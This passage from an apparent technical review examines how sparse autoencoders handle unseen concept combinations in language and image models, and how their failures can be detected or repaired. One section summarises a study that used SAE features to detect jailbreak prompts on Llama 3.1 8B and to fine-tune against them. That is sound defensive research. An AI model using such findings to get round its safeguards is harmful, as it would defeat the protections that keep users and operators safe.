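The audit doesn't explain this result, but the fixed number of removed features is a likely cause. In the synthetic test, the unwanted attribute consists of one or two true concepts. A perfect SAE represents it with one or two features, so removing 10 also removes at least eight unrelated ones. If one of those carries the attribute that the classifier should use, accuracy falls. An SAE that spreads each concept over many features loses less accuracy when one useful feature is removed. Removing 500 features would make the problem much worse, which fits the negative value in the table.

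Some of the evidence against SCR is weaker than the advice to avoid it suggests. Karvonen and colleagues base their main results on removing 20 features, and SCR still agreed with the true ranking when 20 or fewer were removed. Their reported margins of 30% to 40% for Matryoshka SAEs are also larger than the noise that Chanin measured. He found that SCR's agreement with the true ranking ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data, but three of the four variants had only five trained SAEs each, few enough for a rank correlation to vary that much by chance.

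Both scores can also detect a fault that some other tests miss. When Chanin shuffled the directions in an SAE's dictionary, the SAE's sparse-probing score stayed the same, because that test uses only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is less convincing because the intact SAE's score varied by 0.029 between repeats. SCR can therefore identify a broken SAE and perhaps a large difference between designs, but it is unreliable for judging which of two similar SAEs separates concepts better.

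### An SAE that has never seen a male nurse

In the original experiment, the new combinations were missing only from the classifier's training data. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on about 2 billion tokens from The Pile, a large general text collection also used to train Pythia. They didn't filter it, so it presumably includes many mentions of male nurses and female professors. The unedited classifier's errors therefore aren't evidence that the SAEs had trouble with these combinations. The classifier made those errors because it had learned the wrong one of two rules that fit its training data.

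SHIFT's results show that SAE features can help a classifier handle combinations that are new to it, if the SAE's training data included them and someone knows which features to remove. The results don't show what would happen if that data had included no male nurses.

SHIFT could then fail because of feature absorption. If every nurse in the SAE's training text is a woman, but many of the women are not nurses, the SAE may absorb "female" into its "nurse" feature and leave the "female" feature inactive for nurses. Someone inspecting the "nurse" feature would see text about nursing and keep the feature. Removing the "female" feature would then remove gender from the biographies of female professors but not from those of female nurses.

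The classifier could still use gender to recognise nurses, even after retraining, because the cue would still separate the two groups in the training set. Male nurses lack the cue, so the classifier would be more likely to mistake them for professors. It would make fewer errors on female professors, because their "female" feature is active and SHIFT removes it. Scoring male nurses and female professors separately would reveal this difference, which overall accuracy would hide.

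To test the prediction, researchers could train two SAEs on equal amounts of text, with male nurses excluded from one SAE's text, and use each SAE to apply SHIFT to the same classifier. The people judging the features should not know which SAE the features came from. Otherwise they might look harder for traces of gender in one SAE than in the other, and the comparison would partly measure their effort.

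## Images with unseen combinations: when the network itself does not add its concepts

Pythia-70M's training data probably included many male nurses, so we can learn little from the biography experiments about networks trained without a given combination. We can only assume that y = Az holds for such a network. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use this equation to generate all their synthetic activations, including those for the withheld combinations, so their experiments can't show what happens when the equation fails. Images are well suited to testing this because researchers can render any shape in any colour and train a network on only some of the pairs.

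### One extra term

Suppose a network responds to two concepts with the activation

y = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₁z₂c.

The last term is an interaction, which is zero unless both concepts are present. Let a₁, a₂ and c be perpendicular unit vectors. If the pair never occurs in the SAE's training data, neither does the direction c, so nothing in training leads the SAE to learn a feature for c.

When both concepts appear at strength 1, features 1 and 2 can have exactly the right strengths and still fail to explain c, which makes up a third of the activation's squared length. At strengths of 0.5, the unexplained part is only a ninth, because the product z₁z₂ shrinks faster than the strengths do.

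A large SAE will probably have other features that overlap with c. Suppose features 3 and 4 represent unrelated concepts, with directions 0.6c + 0.8d and 0.6c − 0.8d, where d is perpendicular to everything else. When both have strength 0.83, their d parts cancel and they add up to roughly c. The code (1, 1, 0.83, 0.83) then reconstructs the activation almost perfectly but includes two concepts that are not in the image.

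Per-sample inference doesn't fix this. FISTA would also activate features 3 and 4, at slightly lower strengths, because they reduce the reconstruction error. Even an oracle dictionary wouldn't help, because it contains the directions of the concepts and c is not one of them. c is effectively a new concept for the SAE, even though the image only combines two old ones.

An interaction can also distort the reading of a familiar concept. If c is −0.6a₁ instead, the reading for concept 1 is z₁ − 0.6z₁z₂, which falls from 1 to 0.4 when concept 2 is added at full strength. A probe trained without examples of the two concepts together would put its threshold at about 0.5 and miss concept 1 when both are present. A probe trained on all four cases could use a threshold of 0.2 and classify every case correctly, so the information is still in the network.

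One response is to let the SAE's decoder model interactions. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for pairs and triples of features, and an ordinary SAE is the special case without them. PolySAE derives all the interactions from one small set of shared projections, because 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own term. It can therefore predict an interaction for a pair it was never trained on, but the network's own interaction may not follow the same pattern.

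### Withholding combinations from an image network

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) withheld combinations of concepts from the network itself. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch to label two concepts in each image, such as shape and colour. Their five datasets include coloured handwritten digits, simple 2D and 3D shapes, and realistic renderings of animals. A workshop version of the paper is called *Beyond Decodability*.

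Each concept has n possible values, and each value appears in training with only k values of the other concept. With four shapes, four colours and k = 2, the network trains on 8 of the 16 pairs and is tested on the other 8. Properties without labels, such as position and rotation, vary freely. The network's classifiers are also trained without those 8 test pairs, and no SAE is used.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs but often failed on new ones. Accuracy on digits dropped by about 78%, while accuracy on the orientation of one set of shapes dropped by only 3%. If anything, these results overstate the networks' accuracy, because the researchers used the test scores to choose the best version of each network.

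They also gave the networks up to four times as many images of the same pairs, and accuracy on new pairs still dropped by 60% to 80%. They conclude that more data of the same kind is not enough. However, this test used k = 1, so every shape came in only one colour. A network could therefore label every training image correctly by colour alone, however many images there were. A test with k = 2 would be more informative, because colour would no longer determine shape.

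More varied pairs did help. The researchers increased the share of possible pairs in the training data and measured accuracy on unseen pairs. They then trained a new linear probe on every pair to see whether the activations contained the concepts at all. To measure how close the activations were to sums, they also estimated one vector per concept value, added the two vectors for each image, and calculated the share of the variation in activations (R²) that the sums explained.

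| Share of pairs in training | Accuracy of probe trained on all pairs | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Concepts entangled |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Beginning to emerge |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

The middle row matches the example in which concept 1's reading fell to 0.4. The activations contain both concepts, but a classifier trained on familiar pairs can't reliably detect them in new pairs. Additive structure appeared only when the network had seen most of the pairs.

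The R² values average over familiar and unseen pairs, so above 75% they mostly reflect familiar ones. Differences in position or rotation can also lower R² without any interaction between the labelled concepts. Since additivity and accuracy both rose with the variety of the training data, the experiment doesn't show that additivity caused the better accuracy.

### Why two examples per value can be enough

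There is also a theoretical reason to expect additivity to help. Suppose every activation is exactly the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector. Then

red circle = red square − blue square + blue circle,

so three familiar pairs determine the activation for the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with additive activations, k = 2 is enough for a linear classifier to label every unseen pair correctly.

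The subtraction works only if the training pairs link all the values. Suppose squares and circles come only in red and blue, and stars and hearts only in green and yellow. Each value has two partners, but no chain of training pairs connects squares to stars, so subtraction can't produce a red star.

The proof also assumes that the 2n shape and colour vectors span 2n − 1 dimensions, which allows almost no superposition. The three-concept example has too few dimensions to meet this assumption, which is why its linear probe missed half the positives even though the activations were perfectly additive. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when concepts have many values.

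In a later paper, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, reverse the question and ask what must be true of a network whose concepts a linear probe can read in every combination. They consider yes-or-no concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on a small set of combinations. One such set contains a starting combination plus one variant for each concept, which for 10 concepts means 11 of the 1,024 combinations. If every set of this kind produces a probe that is right about all combinations and always gives the same probabilities, two things follow:

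- Each activation is a sum with one vector per concept.
- Changing one concept moves the activation in a direction perpendicular to the change for any other concept.

This theorem is weaker than its title suggests because it requires identical probabilities. If c were −0.3a₁ in the earlier example, concept 1's reading would fall from 1 to 0.7 when concept 2 was also present. A threshold of 0.5 would still give the right label, although the activations aren't additive. Small interactions are therefore acceptable if only the labels matter.

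The theorem also conflicts with superposition. A layer with d dimensions can hold at most d perpendicular directions, so a network that stores more than d concepts can, at best, meet the second condition for only some of them.

### Finished image models are only partly additive

Uselis and colleagues tested these conditions on CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of concept vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variation relevant to the probes, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. The researchers also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. Models with more additive activations did better on the unseen combinations.

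In the 2025 experiments, the researchers estimated concept vectors for already trained models from two pairs per value. The best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept in every dataset, but no model was perfect on everything. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 did best on shape.

Both tests withhold combinations only from the probe, because the models were already trained. But LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images used to train some CLIP models, also has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple". A trained model may therefore be additive for common pairs but much less so for rare ones, and an average R² would hide the difference.

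High probe accuracy doesn't show that a network is additive. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover concepts even from a random network, if the network has enough units. They therefore also predict activations from concepts. In a simulation with two concepts and 1,024 units, probes recovered the concepts almost perfectly from every network. But the concepts explained 99% of the variation in activations for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% for one trained without the penalty, and about 20% for a random network. With real images, a low percentage doesn't prove that the concepts interact, because the activations might also describe other content.

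### An image class that the SAE never saw

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead withheld one class of images from the SAE. They used activations from DINOv3, an already trained image model, on Imagenette, a dataset of ten easily distinguished kinds of object. They trained SAEs with and without the class for tench, a freshwater fish.

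To detect tench, the researchers used labelled images to rank features by how well each picked out the fish. They then counted an image as tench only if all the top N features were active, and chose the N that worked best. The table shows F1 scores.

| SAE | Tench in SAE's training data | Tench withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the training data, a single Top-K feature reached 0.98. Without it, the best result came from combining features learned on other classes. The combination for the ReLU SAE had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so nearly everything it picked out was a tench, but it missed 39% of the tench images. Withholding tench barely affected the other nine classes.

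This is better described as reuse of old features for a new class than as compositional generalisation, the term Zhang and colleagues use. Nobody has specified which familiar concepts make up a tench, so the test can't show whether the SAE handles a new combination of them correctly. But the drop must come from the SAE or the rule for combining its features, because DINOv3 never changed and a linear classifier could separate tench from the other classes in DINOv3's activations with an error of about 1 in 100,000. Tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate, so the drop might be larger for another class.

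In the paper's second comparison for Imagenette, a linear classifier on the raw activations had an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of features reached 0.897 for Top-K SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. These scores can't be for tench alone, because the Top-K score lies between the 0.98 and 0.80 in the table. They are presumably averages over classes, and if so they mostly measure what the SAEs lose on familiar classes.

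Zhang and colleagues warn that the linear classifier and the SAE features did not receive matching supervision. They fitted the classifier directly to the labels and scored it on the same images. The classifier could also weight each of the activation's 768 entries differently, whereas the rule for SAE features only checks whether all the chosen features are active. Fitting the same kind of classifier to the SAE codes and testing both on new images would show how much of the gap comes from the SAE.

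*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Classifiers trained on SAE features of photographs generalized to other kinds of picture, such as pencil sketches and artistic renderings. This test involved a covariate shift in style, with the same classes throughout.

### Giving the SAE the concept labels

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE in which people specify the support, meaning which entries of the code are nonzero. Every training example comes with a list of its concepts, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback". Each concept has a block of ten numbers in the code, which are zero when the concept is absent and take the same learned values whenever it is present. The SAE has no encoder and no sparsity penalty.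 Training adjusts only these values and the decoder to reconstruct the activations.

Because a concept's ten numbers never vary between examples and the decoder is linear, each concept always adds one fixed vector vₖ. The reconstruction is

ŷ = Σ vₖ, summed over the concepts present.

This is y = Az with every concept either on or off. It also means that, in this version, the decoder could express everything with blocks of one number that it can with blocks of ten, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks would separate concepts more finely.

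The researchers trained the system on about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. The activations are the prompt embeddings, the numbers the image generator receives in place of the words. To change a character's hair from brown to blond, the researchers subtract one vector and add another, then generate an image from the result.

In their main examples, a brown-haired, blue-eyed character is on horseback or on a boat. The training prompts for those situations included no character with both blond hair and blue eyes. Other prompts may have included one, since another of the paper's examples starts with a blond, blue-eyed character in a car. The missing combination is therefore one of hair colour, eye colour and situation. The researchers found that the hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they looked at, though other parts of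 the image sometimes changed as well.

This success is evidence that the prompt embeddings are additive enough to change hair colour. It is only weak evidence about whether an ordinary SAE would work, because the supervised SAE used labels to identify the concepts. The combination was missing only from the supervised SAE's data, and Stable Diffusion had probably been trained on images of blond, blue-eyed riders. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case, and they judged the images by eye without comparing other methods. The example prompts also share a template, which keeps each attribute in about the same place in the sentence and probably makes simple addition work better.

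### Telling a network failure from an SAE failure

An experimenter can measure the interaction before involving an SAE. Write y₁₁ for the activation when both concepts are present, y₁₀ and y₀₁ when only one is, and y₀₀ when neither is. Then

ĉ = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

cancels everything except the interaction. With rendered images, the four versions can be identical in every other respect. With photographs, the experimenter has to average over many images of each kind. Real networks are never exactly additive, so the size of ĉ means most in comparison with its size for familiar pairs.

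The same four activations can show whether the interaction causes the SAE's error. The experimenter computes y₁₀ + y₀₁ − y₀₀, the activation an additive network would have produced, and encodes both this sum and the real y₁₁. If the SAE's code is right for the sum but wrong for y₁₁, the network's interaction is responsible. If the code is wrong for the sum as well, the SAE fails even when concepts add perfectly. In the first example above, the sum gives the correct code (1, 1, 0, 0), and the false features appear only with the real activation.

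Judging the codes requires a reference, such as the features that are active when each concept appears alone. Mencattini and colleagues found that SAEs for image models can split one object among several features, so comparing whole codes is safer than comparing single features. Toy data provides a further check on the SAE. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), activations are exact sums of known directions, so if the codes don't combine predictably, the failure must come from the SAE.

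These tests locate the fault but don't show whether missing training data caused it. To find that out, researchers would have to train the network with and without the pair, and train two SAEs on each network.

| Pair in network's training data | Pair in SAE's training data | What the errors measure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Baseline |
| Yes | No | Effect of the gap in the SAE's data |
| No | Yes | Effect of the gap in the network's data |
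| No | No | Combined effect of both gaps |

The probe's training data should include the pair in all four cases, so that gaps in that data don't add to the errors. Uselis and colleagues' image sets would suit this experiment because they already specify which pairs are in the network's training data.

Reconstruction error would be a poor measure for the third row, because an SAE trained on the pair can learn a feature for c and reconstruct the activation perfectly even if the network doesn't add its concepts. The experimenter would have to check whether the features for the two original concepts still have the right strengths, and whether the SAE has learned a feature that responds only to the pair.

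## Detecting and repairing failures when the true concepts are unknown

Without knowing the true concepts, researchers can't compute MCC or support precision for a real network. They can still observe the activation, the SAE's code, the reconstruction and the network's output. From these, they can check for four possible signs of failure: a large reconstruction error, an unusual number of active features, an unusual pattern of features, and a change in the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

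An SAE can encode an unusual input correctly, so a signal that detects unusual inputs does not necessarily detect wrong codes. For example, an SAE trained on photographs may still correctly encode a sketch of a dog. Published tests mostly measure how well a signal detects unusual inputs, but people who rely on SAE features need to know when the codes are wrong.

### Typos and the number of active features

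In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) counted active SAE features while adding typos to text. They trained a small GPT-2 model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and trained SAEs on the model's activations for the same stories. The stories should contain no typos, so neither the model nor the SAEs should have seen any. When every word contained a typo, the SAE at layer 6 activated nearly 30% more distinct features per text than on clean text.

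The researchers repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with an existing SAE of 65,536 features, using exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Typos in 5% of words lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as they added typos. The effects were smaller on a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions the model had seen in training. There, typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by about 10%.

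Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers, but the count alone can't show this. If the network has a separate representation for misspellings, an SAE trained on clean stories would have to rebuild that representation from unrelated features, as with the interaction between two concepts.

The researchers combine two signals in an "energy score". In the notation used so far, it is

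‖y − Wh‖²/s + Σ hᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the median reconstruction error on the training data and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples that activate feature i. A feature at strength 1 adds 4.6 to the score if it is active on 1% of examples, and nothing if it is active on half of them. The researchers used only SAEs with an L1 penalty, because a Top-K SAE always has the same number of active features.

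The table shows how well the score separated clean stories from stories with typos, measured by AUC. Mahalanobis distance, an older method, measures how far an activation lies from the training average, relative to the usual spread in each direction.

| Signal | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

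The SAE therefore gave a modest advantage over a method that needs no SAE. Reconstruction error probably contributed little to this advantage. Taken literally, the formula makes the first term about 1 for a typical activation, but the average score was 528 on clean stories and 569 on stories with typos in half the words. Nearly all of the score must then come from the second term, although according to the paper, the two terms are meant to be on a similar scale.

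### Jailbreaks and transcription errors

Suresh and colleagues also ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, and 46% of them succeeded. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3. Selecting the features this way made some difference inevitable. A detector that used only the number of extra features classified 67.8% of prompts correctly. All the prompts were jailbreak attempts, so the result doesn't show how well the signal would separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

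They then fine-tuned the model so that its feature strengths on successful jailbreaks moved towards the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and the model refused harmless requests no more often than before. This repairs the network's behaviour but leaves the SAE unchanged. It also needs examples of successful jailbreaks, so it works only on failures that are already known.

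The same method raised the model's accuracy on questions about faulty speech transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%, but it also raised accuracy on the clean versions from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap between the two shrank by only about one percentage point, so most of the gain had little to do with the shift.

### Comparing an image's code with its class

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) use the pattern of active features to detect unfamiliar images. They trained Top-K SAEs on several layers of two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs. For each class and layer, they stored the average SAE code. Their method, SAID, computes the cosine similarity between a new image's code and the average code for its predicted class at each layer, then averages these similarities into a score. It flags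 images with low scores as unfamiliar.

The main tests used eight image datasets outside ImageNet's classes, ranging from handwritten digits to medical scans. With ViT-B/16, SAID had an average AUC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. With ResNet-50, it led only narrowly, 0.896 to 0.893. SAID also had the best average on three datasets that keep ImageNet's classes but change how the images look.

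The results were much worse for images that resemble the training data. With ViT-B/16, the AUC was 0.986 for handwritten digits but 0.726 for SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, 84% of the SSB-Hard images also passed. New combinations of familiar concepts should be at least as hard to detect, since no single concept in them is new.

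Karmacharya and colleagues also checked the codes more directly by having GPT-5.5 label each feature from the images that activated it most, then judge whether the labels of an image's strongest features fitted that image. The labels fitted familiar images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. This check can detect an active feature for something that isn't in the image, but it can't detect a missing feature because the judge is shown only the active ones.

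### Repairing the dictionary

The fourth signal is how much the network's prediction loss changes when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A large change means that the reconstruction lacks something the later layers use. The change can be small even when the reconstruction error is large, if the error lies in directions that don't affect the prediction.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, use this signal to judge a repair. Their method, GAE, adjusts an SAE's dictionary to a new kind of text but doesn't touch the encoder, so every input keeps the same code. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new text and has two steps:

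1. Find the r directions that carry most of the new activations' squared length, and rotate the dictionary so that its own main directions line up with them.
2. Refit the dictionary to reconstruct the new activations from their existing codes, with penalties for straying from the rotated dictionary or from those r directions.

The researchers chose the settings separately for each case and skipped the second step in four of the six main SAE tests. Once the settings were fixed, the repair took under three seconds for the two smaller models. Retraining an SAE took 39 minutes to four hours.

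The method is based on the idea that a shift turns the network's main directions away from the dictionary's. Lim and colleagues call this misalignment the *faithfulness gap*. They prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the extra squared length an activation loses when projected onto the dictionary's main directions.

For SAEs, however, the gap was already large before any shift. It was 9.8 on familiar text and 11.0 on financial filings. With 64 directions, the gap can range from 0 to 11.3, and by a rough calculation two random sets of directions in GPT-2 Small would have a gap of about 10.8. The SAE's main directions were therefore poorly aligned even on familiar text, and the shift can explain only a small part of the misalignment.

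Lim and colleagues measure faithfulness by setting the 32 features that matter most for a prediction to zero. They divide the resulting drop in the predicted token's score by the change from setting every feature to zero. A higher value means the chosen features matter more. The value can exceed 1 because the remaining features may lower the token's score. The table compares the original SAE with the repaired one.

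| Model and text | Feature removal, original | Feature removal, GAE | Change in loss, original | Change in loss, GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, recent web text | 0.796 | 0.871 | 0.0185 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.0089 | 0.0037 |
| GPT-2 Small, hallucination prompts | 1.134 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B, familiar text | 1.438 | 1.508 | 0.0246 | 0.0242 |
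| Pythia-1.4B, recent web text | 1.536 | 1.677 | 0.0216 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 1.690 | 1.946 | 0.0170 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia-1.4B, hallucination prompts | 1.425 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination prompts | 0.789 | 0.794 | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

GAE improved both measures in every row, but only slightly for Llama. It also beat or nearly matched methods that retrain the SAE on the new text. Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers chose GAE's settings using these same measures on held-out examples of the shifted text.

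The Pythia results don't show the loss of faithfulness that GAE is meant to reverse. The original SAE scored 1.438 on familiar text and between 1.425 and 1.690 on shifted text, so by this measure the shifts hardly harmed it, though scores on different texts may not be directly comparable. GAE did help more on shifted text than on familiar text, where the gain was only 0.07.

### What a new combination would do to each signal

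None of the three studies withheld a combination of familiar concepts. Some jailbreaks may combine familiar concepts in new ways, but the tests don't separate this from other differences between prompts. We can still work out how the signals would respond to the failures in earlier examples.

| Failure on the new combination | Reconstruction error | Active features | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
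| The code is right but the probe is wrong | Normal | Normal | Unchanged |
| Two features suppress each other, giving (0.2, 0, 0) instead of (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Large | One too few | Probably changes |
| A wrong code, (0.7, 0.2, 1.0), rebuilds the same activation | None | One too many | Unchanged |
| Unrelated features stand in for an interaction | Near zero | Two too many | Nearly unchanged |
| The Christmas feature adds winter to Christmas in July | Large | Normal | Probably changes |

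No column detects the first failure. The SAE makes no mistake in that case, so monitoring only the SAE cannot reveal it.

Errors that are large in a toy example may be hard to detect in a real network. Suppose that 60 concepts contribute equally to an activation and that the SAE normally leaves 20% of its squared length unexplained. Losing one concept raises this to at most about 22%. Counting active features is no more sensitive, because if concepts occur independently, the number present varies by about 8 from one input to the next, which hides one extra feature. Averaging over 1,000 inputs with the same new combination would reveal the extra feature, but only if someone had already grouped those inputs.

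The energy score has a different weakness, because it adds up the rarity of single features and has no term for pairs. Two features that are each active on 1% of examples get the same score whether they often occur together or never have. The score can fall when the features suppress each other. At strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, the two features add 6.4 to the score, but the wrong code (0.2, 0, 0) adds only 0.9. The reconstruction error would have to rise by more than five times its usual median to make up the difference.

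SAID can detect some new pairs. Suppose every waterbird in the Waterbirds training set appears on water, and waterbirds, water and land each have one feature. A picture of a waterbird on land then has a similarity of 0.50 to the class average, compared with 1 for a waterbird on water. But if 5% of the training waterbirds had been on land, the same picture would score 0.54, so the score barely distinguishes a new pair from a rare one.

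Comparing a picture's code with the class average misses other pairs completely. Suppose half the training pictures show waterbirds on a lake by day and half show them at sea at dusk. The class average contains equal amounts of lake, sea, day and dusk, so a waterbird on a lake at dusk scores 0.82, the same as the familiar pictures. The average shows how common each feature is within a class, but not which features occurred together.

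A detector could instead record how often pairs of features occur together. If two features are each active on 1% of a million training tokens, they should occur together about 100 times by chance. If they never did, a later token that activates both is strong evidence of a new combination. For two features each active on one token in 10,000, the expected number is 0.01, so the pair's absence from the records isn't informative. An SAE with 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion pairs, and many of the interesting ones probably involve rare features. The method also fails when the encoder suppresses one of the two features, because the two then never appear together in the code.

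### A repair that can hide the fault

GAE's main directions can change even when only the combinations of concepts change. In the three-concept example, the direction with the most squared length lies about 17 degrees to one side of A₁ in training and about 20 degrees to the other side on the new pair. The faithfulness gap would grow even for an SAE whose dictionary contained the three true directions and needed no repair.

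Refitting such a dictionary could hide the failure without fixing it. The basic SAE gave the activation (0.8, −0.69) the code (0.2, 0, 0), with a large reconstruction error. GAE keeps that code, so it can remove the error only by changing the dictionary. If that activation were the only new data, and we ignore the penalties and the offset, the refit would move feature 1's direction from (2, 0) to about (4, −3.46). The reconstruction would be perfect and the network's output unchanged, but feature 1 would still read 0.2 instead of 0.6. The probe would still miss the dangerous input, and there would no longer be a reconstruction error to warn of the problem.

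The repair suits a different failure, in which one feature has absorbed another concept. If the Christmas feature has absorbed winter, for example, refitting the dictionary on texts about Christmas in July would remove the winter part from the feature's direction and correct the reconstruction. The old dictionary would still be needed for ordinary Christmas texts, so someone would have to check each text for the new combination before choosing which dictionary to use.

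Researchers could use Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic data to test every signal except the change in a network's output. The test should compare new combinations that the SAE encodes correctly with new combinations that it encodes wrongly. If the test compared new combinations with familiar ones, a signal would score well for detecting that concept 1 appears in a new combination, even when the SAE encodes that combination correctly.
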